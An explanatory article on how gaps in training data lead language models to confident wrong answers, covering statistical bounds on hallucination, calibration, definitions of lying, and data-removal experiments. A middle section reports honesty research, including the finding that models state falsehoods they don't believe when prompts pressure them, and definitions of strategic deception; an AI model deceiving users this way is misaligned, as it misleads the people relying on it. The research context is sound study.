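# Can incomplete training data make an AI give misleading answers without any intent to deceive?

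## What counts as incomplete data, a misleading answer and intent to deceive?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text. People ask them about many things that this text covers barely or not at all, and the answers can then be wrong but worded as confidently as correct ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. On 11 November 2025 they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and apparently none of them searched the web. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 described a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange called the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not match.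 DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

All three were wrong. A diagram in the paper gives "Production Guild of Great Britain" as an expansion and "I don't know" as another possible reply, and a chatbot could also have asked where the user had seen the letters. Nothing suggests that anyone wanted users to believe any of the three invented answers. The case illustrates this sort of error well but cannot establish its cause. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, notes how little outsiders know about these models' training data, so nobody outside the companies can say how often, if ever, the right expansion appeared in it.

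### How a language model is made

Developers collect text from books, websites, social media and scientific articles, then filter out duplicates and whatever they judge irrelevant or noisy. The model learns from the remaining text, called the corpus.

The first stage of training is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to each next token, which may be a piece of a word). The training procedure compares this forecast with the word that really came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make that word more probable. The probability of a whole text is the product of these single steps:

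p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Pretraining searches for parameters that make the texts in the corpus as probable as possible. No labels mark sentences as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model is given only examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall distribution.

Pretraining produces a base model, which works like a very capable autocomplete. Given the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", it will tend to continue with a date, because a date usually follows such words. It may do this even if Kalai's birthday appears nowhere in the corpus.

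Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want, and then commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people judge the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements. They then train the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Most of what an assistant can recall about the world comes from pretraining, while post-training has more effect on how it answers, including whether it ever replies "I don't know". The parameters stay fixed after training, but a chatbot can still run a web search or use a document the user supplies.

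### Five ways for training data to be incomplete

Coverage means how fully and how often the training data contain the facts or cases a question is about. It can fall short in five ways.

- The fact is absent. No document in the corpus gives a certain person's birthday.
- The fact is rare. A date of death appears once, in a local obituary.
- The cases are a selected sample. A bank's records show who repaid a loan, but only among the applicants whom the bank accepted.
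- The data stop at a date. A model whose corpus ends in March still names the minister who resigned in May.
- Only one side is on record. Popular histories credit Thomas Edison with the light bulb and pass over everyone else who worked on it.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a fact is missing from the training data or just rare in it. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong, and it also got the title of his doctoral dissertation wrong. Chatbots rarely make such mistakes about country capitals, because most capitals appear many times in the training data. Kalai and colleagues give a statistical argument that a base model will make errors on some facts that appear only once in its training data, even if every sentence in that data is true.

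More data can solve the problem of rare cases, but it helps much less when the sample is selected. The bank can add a million more loans to its records and still learn nothing about the people it turned away. This is selection bias, which means that the cases in the data are not a fair sample of the cases the question is about. Web text has this problem too. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out that online content over-represents some groups by gender, race and nationality.

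The same survey classifies the Edison example as an "imitative falsehood", meaning a falsehood that a model copies from its data. That label fits where the texts state outright that Edison alone invented the bulb. But Edison did play a large part in developing and selling it, and a model could form the same lopsided picture from many accurate accounts of that part and few of his predecessors. The example therefore doesn't clearly separate false data from missing data. Shao describes a clearer case of false material. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above its search results, presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. That error came from a false text rather than a gap in the data.

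A gap in the prompt, the text that the model receives from the user, is different from a gap in the training data. Suppose someone types "summarise the attached contract" and forgets to attach it. Even with complete training data, the model would have nothing to summarise, and the remedy is for the user to attach the file. Alansari and Luqman also separate the two problems, listing data problems under the collection of the corpus and vague prompts under the use of the model. Their example of a vague prompt is "Explain recent breakthroughs in energy", to which a model might respond with an invented "quantum solar cell" and an invented scientist.

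The PGGB question has elements of both. Four letters with no context may stand for several things, so Kalai and colleagues count a request for more context as one of the good replies. Before blaming the training data for a bad answer, an evaluator therefore has to check that the question could be answered as asked.

### False, misleading and incomplete answers

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about the side effects of a medicine that has six known ones. If the chatbot answers that there are none, the answer is false. If it answers "nausea and headache", both are real side effects, but the patient will probably conclude that the list is complete, so the answer is misleading by omission. If it answers that nausea and headache are two of the side effects and that there are others it cannot list, the answer is only incomplete. The patient knows less than she wanted to, but she has not picked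 up a false belief.

The second and third replies convey the same two facts, but a reasonable listener would draw different conclusions from them. Those conclusions depend on the question as well as the answer. If the patient had asked for any two side effects, "nausea and headache" would have been a good reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) discusses a human example in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. A truthful statement made in order to mislead is called a palter. A model with one-sided training data can mislead a reader in the same way, but whether anything in the model corresponds to Mary's purpose is a separate question.

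Research on factual errors mostly sorts answers differently. OpenAI distinguishes accurate answers, errors and abstentions, where the model says "I don't know" or asks for more information instead of guessing. This works well for questions with one short right answer, such as a birthday. It has no obvious place for an answer that gives two true side effects as if they were the whole list. Kalai and colleagues call their own version of the scheme deliberately simple. Error rates measured this way mostly reflect false answers, and can miss many answers that mislead by omission.

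The usual word for a false answer of this kind is hallucination, meaning a plausible, confidently stated falsehood produced by a model. Alansari and Luqman also apply the term to statements that the source material doesn't support, a few of which may be true. In their example, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which may well be accurate but isn't in the reference text. The narrower sense is more useful when the concern is that people will form false beliefs. In either sense, the word describes the output without specifying what caused it.

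### Accuracy, honesty and lies

A model can give a wrong answer because its belief is wrong or because its statement differs from its belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), an honesty test from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, separates these cases by comparing the truth T, the model's belief B and its statement S. A model is accurate when B matches T and honest when S matches B.

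Here, a model's "belief" means the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it either way. To find it, Ren and colleagues ask the model about the same point three times in neutral words, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters. They record the model as having no belief on the point if its answers disagree.

If a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so whenever anyone asks, it is inaccurate but honest. Another model might answer "Canberra" to every neutral question, then write "Sydney" in a brochure because the prompt gives it a reason to. That model is dishonest in the brochure even though it is accurate about the capital. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose strongly with training computation (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). A test that only checks answers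 against the facts will therefore make a more knowledgeable model look more honest than it is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies four conditions in the traditional definition of lying: a speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it is true. The statement does not have to actually be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies when he sends his interrogators to a cemetery where he thinks his comrade is not hiding, even though the comrade turns out to be there. A politician who sincerely but wrongly announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction has not lied. Mary's reply about Valentino is not a lie either, because she believes what she says, and neither is silence, because it is not a statement. Some philosophers reject these last two conclusions and count any intentional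 deception as lying.

The definition is easy to apply to a model that consistently believes something false and says so, because the model is mistaken but has not lied. The chatbot that gave three different birthdays for Kalai is harder to classify. If it failed the consistency check in the same way, it would have no belief about the date, and Ren and colleagues would not count its answer as a lie. Philosophers' definitions differ on this point. The traditional definition requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false. A 1973 version by the philosopher Isenberg, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most widely accepted, requires only that the speaker "does not believe it" and intends the hearer to believe it. Under Isenberg's definition, a confident guess by a speaker who has no idea of the answer could be a lie. Many errors that come from missing data are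 guesses of this kind, so whether they count as lies under his definition depends on whether the model intends the user to believe them.

AI safety researchers most often call the serious case strategic deception. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, defines it as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. This can include true statements chosen to mislead, but it excludes lies that aren't part of a systematic attempt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses essentially the same definition and expressly distinguishes strategic deception from being incorrect, hallucinating, and stating a known falsehood without deceptive intent.

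Both definitions require a belief and an aim, and researchers disagree about whether language models have either. Shao holds that hallucinations arise without explicit beliefs or communicative goals. Ren and colleagues see mounting evidence that models have beliefs in a meaningful sense, though they grant that belief in the human sense is still debated. Thormann (2026) writes that whether such systems can be said to have beliefs and intentions is heavily debated, and Smith and colleagues think the question may have no determinate answer for current models. Others, including the survey *AI Deception* (2025), define deception by its effects on the receiver, so they don't have to ask what the sender intended.

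## Why does a missing fact produce a wrong answer and not silence?

A base model tends to continue the words "was born on" with a date, even if its training data never gave the right one. Without that information, it spreads its probability over the possible dates, so almost all of the probability falls on wrong ones.

This is harder to prove than it looks because some models never state a falsehood, such as one that replies "I don't know" to everything or one that only repeats sentences from an error-free corpus. Kalai and colleagues deal with these cases by linking a model's errors to how well its probabilities match real text, since both of these models match it badly.

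### Writing valid text and recognising it

Kalai and colleagues start their argument with the set of all plausible texts, which excludes gibberish, and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. A true statement of someone's birthday belongs to V, and so does "I don't know Zdan's birthday". For hallucinations, E contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood. The training texts come from a distribution, p, that gives E zero probability, so the corpus can have gaps but contains nothing false. The trained model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a text in E.

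They then consider a second task, "Is it valid?", in which a classifier receives one text and has to label it valid or erroneous. Half of the test texts come from p, and the other half are errors picked at random from E, each with the same chance. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The share of test texts that it labels wrongly is err_iiv. The theorem connects the two rates:

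err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

A classifier that can't tell valid texts from errors gets about half of them wrong, so 2 × err_iiv can be as high as 1. The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. The symbol δ stands for one kind of miscalibration. For the group of texts that each get a probability above 1/|E| from the model, δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives the group and the group's share of real text.

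If the corpus omits a person's birthday and we ignore "I don't know" for now, there is one valid answer and there are 364 errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

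The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. When the classifier accepts an error as valid, the model generates that text with a probability above 1/|E|, but the text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Now suppose it rejects valid texts. The model gives each of these a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they get at most |V|/|E|. But if real text often falls into this low-probability group, a calibrated model has to give the whole group about as much probability as it has in real text. The valid texts can take up only a little of that probability, so the rest goes to errors. With the missing birthday, the dates together get as much probability as they have in real text, and only one of them is right.

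### Why pretraining keeps δ small

When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. A small δ is a much weaker requirement because it concerns only one threshold. Even a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of 0, so a small δ doesn't mean that a model is any good.

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over real texts x. The loss is high when the model gives little probability to text that people write. Suppose 70% of real text falls into the group above the threshold, but the model gives that group 90% of its probability, so δ is 0.2. Lowering the model's share to 70%, with no other change, reduces the loss by about 0.15 (in natural logarithms).

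Kalai and colleagues show that this holds in general. They multiply all the probabilities above the threshold by a factor s and rescale so that the total is still 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s has magnitude δ, so if δ isn't 0, a small change in s would lower the loss. A model at a local minimum should therefore have a δ close to 0, if it is flexible enough to make this simple adjustment.

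The same cross-entropy loss also discourages silence. Suppose real text answers a birthday question 60% of the time and says "I don't know" 40% of the time. A model that always says "I don't know" has a δ of 0.6. This puts the theorem's lower bound on errors below zero, so the theorem doesn't rule out an error rate of zero for this model. But the model gives zero probability to the date that appears in 60% of real replies, so its cross-entropy loss is infinite. A model that only repeats its corpus has the same problem because it gives zero probability to every new sentence.

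Adding more admissions of ignorance to the corpus doesn't solve this. A calibrated model learns to produce "I don't know" about as often as the writers in its corpus do, but those writers were admitting gaps in their own knowledge, which differ from the gaps in the corpus. For example, an obituary writer knows the date of death even if the obituary is missing from the corpus.

### Estimating what the corpus left out

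How often a base model errs this way depends on how often a question is about something the corpus never mentioned. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the probability that the next example is one that hasn't appeared before. Nobody can count it directly because the sample doesn't contain those examples, but Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of examples in a sample that occur exactly once.

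Suppose a corpus contains ten birthday statements, with four about Ann, three about Ben, and one each about Cem, Dov and Eva. Three of the ten are the only statement about their subject, so the singleton rate is 3/10, and about 30% of further birthday statements should be about people the corpus never mentions.

To see why, we can remove one of the ten statements at random and check whether the other nine mention the same person. They do if the statement was about Ann or Ben, but not if it was about Cem, Dov or Eva. The removed statement therefore has a 3/10 chance of concerning a new person, and the next statement to arrive has roughly the same chance. Ten statements are far too few for a reliable estimate. With a million, the estimate is within about half a percentage point of the true missing mass, with 95% confidence, according to a guarantee in the supplement to Kalai and colleagues.

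The singleton rate of 30% is an estimate for people such as Fay and Gus, who appear nowhere in the corpus. It is not the share of people whom the model gets wrong, since the birthdays of Cem, Dov and Eva are in the corpus and a model can memorise them. The rate also counts statements rather than people. Three of the five people in the corpus, or 60%, appear only once, but they account for 30% of the statements.

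### From unseen people to wrong birthdays

Suppose birthdays follow no pattern, so that the corpus gives no clue to Fay's. It then makes no difference if one imagines someone picking her birthday at random after training has finished. However the classifier labels the 365 dates, it will on average be wrong half the time in her case. So err_iiv is at least about half of the missing mass, and doubling it gives the missing mass itself. With the singleton rate, sr, as the estimate of the missing mass, the result is a bound that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

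err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and |E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion examples and a δ of 0, the bound is 18.9%. With a million examples it falls to 7.7%, because the allowance for sampling error is much larger.

Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is almost this low. It memorises every birthday in the corpus. For anyone else, it says "I don't know" as often as real text does and otherwise picks a date at random. With a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%, its error rate is at most about 20%, so nobody could prove that all calibrated models must have a much higher one. Kalai and colleagues cite follow-up experiments that largely support the relationship between singleton rate and error rate.

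Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already derived a similar bound for a model that generates statements without a prompt. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna" because many people write such sentences, but a model that makes up the whole sentence will almost always describe a lunch that never took place. If half of all such sentences occur only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it reports. The newer work adds prompts and "I don't know" replies, and uses the "Is it valid?" task to cover errors unrelated to missing data.

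### Why clean data are not enough and capitals are safe

The bound already assumes that every sentence in the corpus is true. Fact-checking the corpus would remove falsehoods that the model might copy, but it wouldn't add any birthdays. A larger corpus would add birthdays, but it would also add new people who appear only once. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the data set grows. They also note that developers work hard to remove duplicates, and that records such as the minutes of public meetings contain unremarkable facts that nobody repeats elsewhere.

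Country capitals come up so often that their singleton rate is practically 0, so the bound places no lower limit on errors about them. This doesn't guarantee correct answers, but it removes a statistical source of error. Birthdays vary more in how often they appear. Many texts give Einstein's, but a private person's may appear once or not at all.

References to books and articles fit the theory less well. A published paper usually turns up on the author's website, in indexes and in other papers' bibliographies, so its singleton rate should be low. Yet language models are known for inventing references, and Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers fined $5,000 after submitting invented court cases. They suspect that the models lack the capacity to store so many titles. If so, the remedy is to let the model consult a database, even one that contains only the training data.

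Counting letters is an even clearer case of an error that missing data doesn't explain. When OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. Language models receive text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters hard for them. DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. So a wrong answer doesn't by itself show that the training data lacked something.

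### Where the argument stops applying

Birthdays suit the theorem because nothing about a person predicts the date. Many other facts follow a pattern, as in Kalai and Vempala's example of people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day. A model can learn the habit and correctly report a lunch it never read about, so its error rate can fall below the singleton rate.

The bound is also useful only when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so |V|/|E| is at least 1 and the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions with C options, one of them correct, and no way to abstain. For these questions, err is at least 2 × (1 − 1/C) times the lowest misclassification rate that a classifier built from that kind of model can reach. If there are two options and the best such classifier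 is no better than a coin toss, err is at least 1/2, the same as guessing.

Kalai and colleagues also assume that users ask about the same things, in the same proportions, as the training text covers. They admit that this is unrealistic and expect even more errors when it doesn't hold. That is plausible for users who ask about obscure people, but users who mostly ask about Einstein would see fewer errors than the singleton rate suggests.

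Calibration matters most for the chatbots that people use. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated as a base model and clearly less so after reinforcement learning. This is only indirect support, because the theorem concerns the probabilities of whole generated statements. But it fits the theory, in which a model can make fewer errors than the singleton rate only if its miscalibration, δ, is large. OpenAI's preprint includes the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models" and describes a simple system that never hallucinates. The system uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training can move an assistant in that direction, although common scoring rules reward guessing. The singleton rate is therefore a prediction about base models and can't be used to estimate how often a current assistant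 invents a birthday.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, make the much stronger claim that every language model must hallucinate. For any list of models, they construct a "truth" that differs from each model's output on at least one input. The construction doesn't involve missing data, gives no error rate, and counts "I don't know" as a failure. They also claim that each model fails on infinitely many inputs, but the proof doesn't work as printed. It matches input number k with model number k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so each model is matched with only one input. The statistical argument makes a weaker claim but is much more informative about gaps in data.

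### Can a model say new things without calibration?

*Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) examines whether a model in Kalai and Vempala's setting could avoid errors by giving up calibration. It defines innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. When everything in that data is true, a model can hallucinate only if it innovates. The paper proves that, with high probability, a model that innovates will also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated.

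This follows from an assumption, also made by Kalai and Vempala, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the corpus. Suppose one unseen statement in a thousand is true. If a model gives 10% of its probability to unseen statements, on average 9.99% of its probability goes to false ones, however it divides that 10%. Giving up calibration reduces these false statements only if the model also stops making unseen statements.

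Kalai and Vempala's bound left open whether a large enough corpus would solve the problem, because under its basic assumptions the bound weakens as the corpus grows, until it no longer rules anything out. Das and Srivastava derive bounds that don't depend on corpus size and conclude that more data can reduce how much is missing but can't by itself eliminate hallucination in a model that still innovates.

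The assumption about unseen statements is strong. A model that has learned arithmetic can correctly write that 572 is less than 120,523 even if nobody has written it before. Kalai and Vempala deliberately exclude such facts because they follow from a rule. The theorem therefore applies to unseen facts that don't, such as a person's birthday or what they ate for lunch, and it doesn't show that all generalisation leads to error.

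### Breadth against validity

A model that only repeats its corpus makes no errors but leaves out everything else that is true. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) contrasts this with a generator that can produce every possible string, which has complete breadth, meaning that it leaves out nothing valid, but no protection against errors. Both are trivial to build, but it is hard to achieve breadth and validity together.

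A separate line of theory, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan began in 2024, studies this problem as a game called language generation in the limit. A "language" here is an infinite set of strings, such as all true statements of some kind. An adversary secretly chooses one language from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must produce a string from that language that hasn't been revealed yet, and it is never told whether it was right. It succeeds if it makes only finitely many errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can succeed for any countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be put in a numbered list.

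The algorithm can therefore eventually avoid errors in this game, but it may end up producing only a vanishing fraction of the language. According to the summary of early results in OpenAI's preprint, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data either produces invalid text or fails to produce the full range of valid text. Kleinberg and Wei later showed that the trade-off can be less severe. They measured breadth as the fraction of the language that the algorithm produces and found an algorithm that reaches one half for every countable collection of languages. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary may reveal the other half itself.

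Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let the algorithm keep making errors forever and ask what share of its outputs must be wrong. For countable collections, it still needs to make only finitely many errors. But for every rate above 0, up to and including 100%, they construct an uncountable collection that an algorithm can handle at that error rate but no lower. For one collection, the adversary can stop any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

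Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, add deadlines, so that a string counts towards breadth only if the algorithm produces it in time. This brings the trade-off back even for countable collections. If a small language lies inside a much larger one and the adversary reveals only strings from the small one, an algorithm that has to stop making errors must stay within the small language, in case that is the right one. If the larger language is the right one, the algorithm has missed the deadlines for most of it. Ganju and colleagues prove that for some collections, every algorithm that eventually stops making errors has a timely breadth of zero. An algorithm can again reach one half if errors may continue at a rate that shrinks towards zero and the deadlines grow faster than in proportion to a string's place in the order.

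The deadline result resembles the missing birthday problem, since in both cases covering more than the data have shown means risking errors. But the game can't replace the singleton bound, because it concerns what happens after unlimited examples. A language model learns from a finite corpus and may still be at the stage where the algorithm makes errors. The basic definition of success sets no limit on how long that stage can last.

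## Do gaps in the data really cause the errors?

The singleton bound describes an idealised base model, so it can't show whether missing text caused a particular chatbot's wrong answer. Suppose a chatbot gets Einstein's birthday right but a local councillor's wrong. Far fewer texts mention the councillor, but she may also share her name with several other people, or the few texts about her may contradict each other. To find out whether the shortage of text caused the mistake, researchers have to change the training text, train the model again and see whether the answer changes.

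Training a large model costs so much that researchers mostly test the effects of changing the training data by training small models or briefly retraining a larger one. These experiments can show whether gaps in the data cause errors, but only in models much weaker than the chatbots people use. With a finished model, researchers can usually only check whether errors are more common where training text is scarce, and that pattern could have other explanations.

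### Learning about invented people

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small language models entirely on biographies of fictional people. Each person has a unique name and six attributes: a date of birth, a birthplace, a university, a degree subject, an employer and a place of residence. James Frida Zhu, for example, was born in Shanghai, has a degree in statistics and works for a company called Global Dynamics. None of these details follows from the others, so a model has to learn who his employer is and can't work it out from his degree.

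A biography consists of six sentences in random order, each built from one of several templates, such as "X is a native of Y". For each person, the researchers kept some templates out of training and used them for testing, so a model that had only memorised whole sentences would fail. Their standard model was tiny by current standards, with 44 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary.

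The model learned in three phases. In the first, which was very short, it learned which birthplaces, employers and degrees occur and how common each one is. By the end of this phase, it predicted as well as a model can without knowing anything about any individual. Its performance then stopped improving for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people it had to learn about. In the third phase, it began to connect names with the right details.

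Zucchet and colleagues think the plateau partly reflects a lack of evidence. The model has to train on several biographies of James Frida Zhu before it can detect that Shanghai belongs with his name in particular. To predict his birthplace, it also has to draw on his name, and a mechanism called attention controls how much each earlier word contributes to the prediction. Attention to names rose throughout the plateau. When the researchers trained a new model from scratch with the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared.

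They also asked the model about people who appeared in none of the biographies. During the plateau, it treated these people like everyone else and spread its probability according to how common each answer was. Once it began to learn about the people in its data, it also began to give specific wrong details about the unseen people. It was less confident in these answers than in its answers about people it had seen, but it was still overconfident.

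Suppose a model has to predict a stranger's university from their name, and there are 100 equally common universities. If it knows nothing about the stranger, it should give each university a probability of 1%, for a cross-entropy loss of 4.6. If it is too confident, and puts 50% on one wrong university and divides the rest equally among the other 99, its loss is 5.3, which is worse than if it had ignored the name.

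The singleton bound doesn't explain this error. The training biographies cover the same people repeatedly, so hardly any fact appears only once and the bound puts the minimum error rate close to zero. The bound also applies only when users ask about the same things the training text covers, and these questions are all about people who aren't in it. Pretraining rewards good predictions about the people in the data, and nothing in this experiment penalised the model for confident answers about anyone else.

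Zucchet and colleagues suggest that such hallucinations may come with accurate recall in current language models. The two appeared at the same time in the experiment, which supports this but doesn't prove that a model can't have one without the other. The difference in confidence is encouraging because it means the model did not treat people missing from its training data exactly like people included in it.

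### How often does a fact have to appear?

A model can fail to learn a fact that is in its training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) measured this in *Train Once, Answer All*, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters that they trained on 210 billion tokens of mostly ordinary text. They ran ten experiments during the same training run, and they found no sign in a separate test that the experiments affected each other.

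For one of these experiments, the researchers took four short texts about realistic but fictitious things and had another language model paraphrase each text 10,000 times. They then mixed paraphrases into the training data. Every 1,000 training steps, an algorithm measured how much probability the model being trained gave to the correct answers to questions about the texts, and compared it with a target that rose steadily from 0 to 0.08. If the probability was below the target, the algorithm added more paraphrases to the next part of the training data, and if it was above, it added fewer.

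By the end, the algorithm had inserted 26 million tokens, or 0.012% of the training data. The probability of the correct answers had reached 0.05, and the model answered 25% of the factual questions correctly. The questions were so specific that a model trained without these texts would almost certainly have got them wrong, so there is little doubt that the texts led to the correct answers. But the model still got three quarters of the questions wrong after training on an average of 6.5 million tokens about each text.

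More repetition would probably have led to more correct answers if the target had been higher, because the algorithm cut the supply of paraphrases whenever the model got ahead of the target. Bordt and Pawelczyk also warn that machine-written paraphrases may be less informative than natural text. Their estimate that the model needed about 0.003% of its training data to learn each text is therefore rough.

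Another experiment in the same run added questions from standard tests, with their correct answers, to the training data. Including each question four times inflated the model's test score by about one percentage point, and including it 144 times inflated the score by 19 points. The model also forgot much of this material as training went on. So a developer who finds the councillor's correct birthday in the corpus can't conclude that the finished model had a good chance of recalling it.

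The amount of text about other people matters too. When Zucchet and colleagues made some people appear much more often than others in the biographies, the plateau became shorter, presumably because the model could learn from the frequent cases how to connect a name with its details. But the model was slower to learn about the people who appeared least. The researchers got better results by training it on a small group of people first and the whole population later.

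Neither group of researchers varied the share of facts that appear exactly once, so their results don't test the singleton bound directly. The results do support the more general idea that rare facts are harder to learn, and they show that a fact can be "rare" even when a great deal of text mentions it.

### Taking away the text behind a fact

Researchers can also start with a real fact that a model has learned, remove the relevant text from the training data and test whether the model still learns the fact. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewriting History* with the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. The developers of OLMo 2 publish its training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

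Suppose that between two checkpoints, the model first learns that Athens is the capital of Greece. Nadkarni and colleagues go back to the earlier checkpoint, replace the documents that mention both Athens and Greece, and repeat the training up to the later checkpoint, keeping all the other documents in the same order. Even identical runs give slightly different results, so the researchers repeat the training several times with the original text and several times with the edited text.

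For facts of this kind, the researchers replaced the documents that mention both names, which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of all documents, depending on the model and the stage of training. Accuracy fell but remained 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always picks the most common answer, such as the most frequent country for questions about where a place is. When the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either name, 17.3% to 43.7% of the total, the model no longer learned the facts at all. Performance on other facts hardly changed, so the edits hadn't made the model worse at everything.

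Nadkarni and colleagues also tested the effect in the other direction by moving documents that mention both names to an earlier point in training. The model then learned more of the facts early, but not all of them, even though the original model had learned every one by the next checkpoint.

Many questions don't contain a pair of names, so for exam-style questions the researchers searched for relevant documents in two ways, by keyword and by similarity of meaning. Replacing these documents reduced accuracy by 3.8 to 41.5 percentage points. The largest drop was on SciQ, a set of science questions, where the smaller model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 48.3%. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 25%.

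The model often learned a fact even after the researchers had removed the text about it. It may have picked up part of the fact before the earlier checkpoint, or pieced it together from several documents that each mentioned something else. The researchers may well also have missed some documents that stated the fact, because their searches were imprecise. GPT-5 judged that between 9.8% and 61.3% of the highest-ranking documents contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and the search method.

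Nadkarni and colleagues retrained the models for only 150 or 500 steps, early in pretraining. Their results show that recent text helps a model learn a fact, but they don't show what would happen if the fact were missing from the entire corpus. In 2023 Kandpal and colleagues had trained a model from scratch after removing 30% of its corpus, but such experiments are expensive.

### Removing facts from a whole language

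Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, removed facts from an entire stage of training. They started with a 572-million-parameter model pretrained in English. They removed sentences about 500 facts, such as the fact that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, from a collection of Persian text. They then continued the model's training on about 60 billion tokens of the Persian text, with some English mixed in to stop it from forgetting what it knew.

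To test a fact, the researchers gave the model five versions of a Persian sentence, one correct and four with similar but wrong answers, and recorded which version it assigned the highest probability. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The English-only model scored 26.0%, which is therefore a better estimate than 20% of what a model can achieve without learning any Persian.

| Persian training text | Text removed | Correct, all facts | Correct, facts missed in English |
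|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% | 32.1% |
| Without random sentences unrelated to the facts | 7.79% | 47.2% | 30.1% |
| Without sentences naming both Einstein and Princeton | 0.61% | 40.0% | 30.1% |
| Without any sentence naming Einstein | 8.50% | 32.4% | 24.4% |
| None (English-only model) | – | 26.0% | 24.1% |

(Einstein and Princeton stand for all 500 facts.)

Training on the complete Persian text raised accuracy by 20.6 percentage points. More than two thirds of this gain disappeared when the researchers removed every sentence that named the subject. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text made no real difference, so the drop came from losing those particular sentences, not from having less text.

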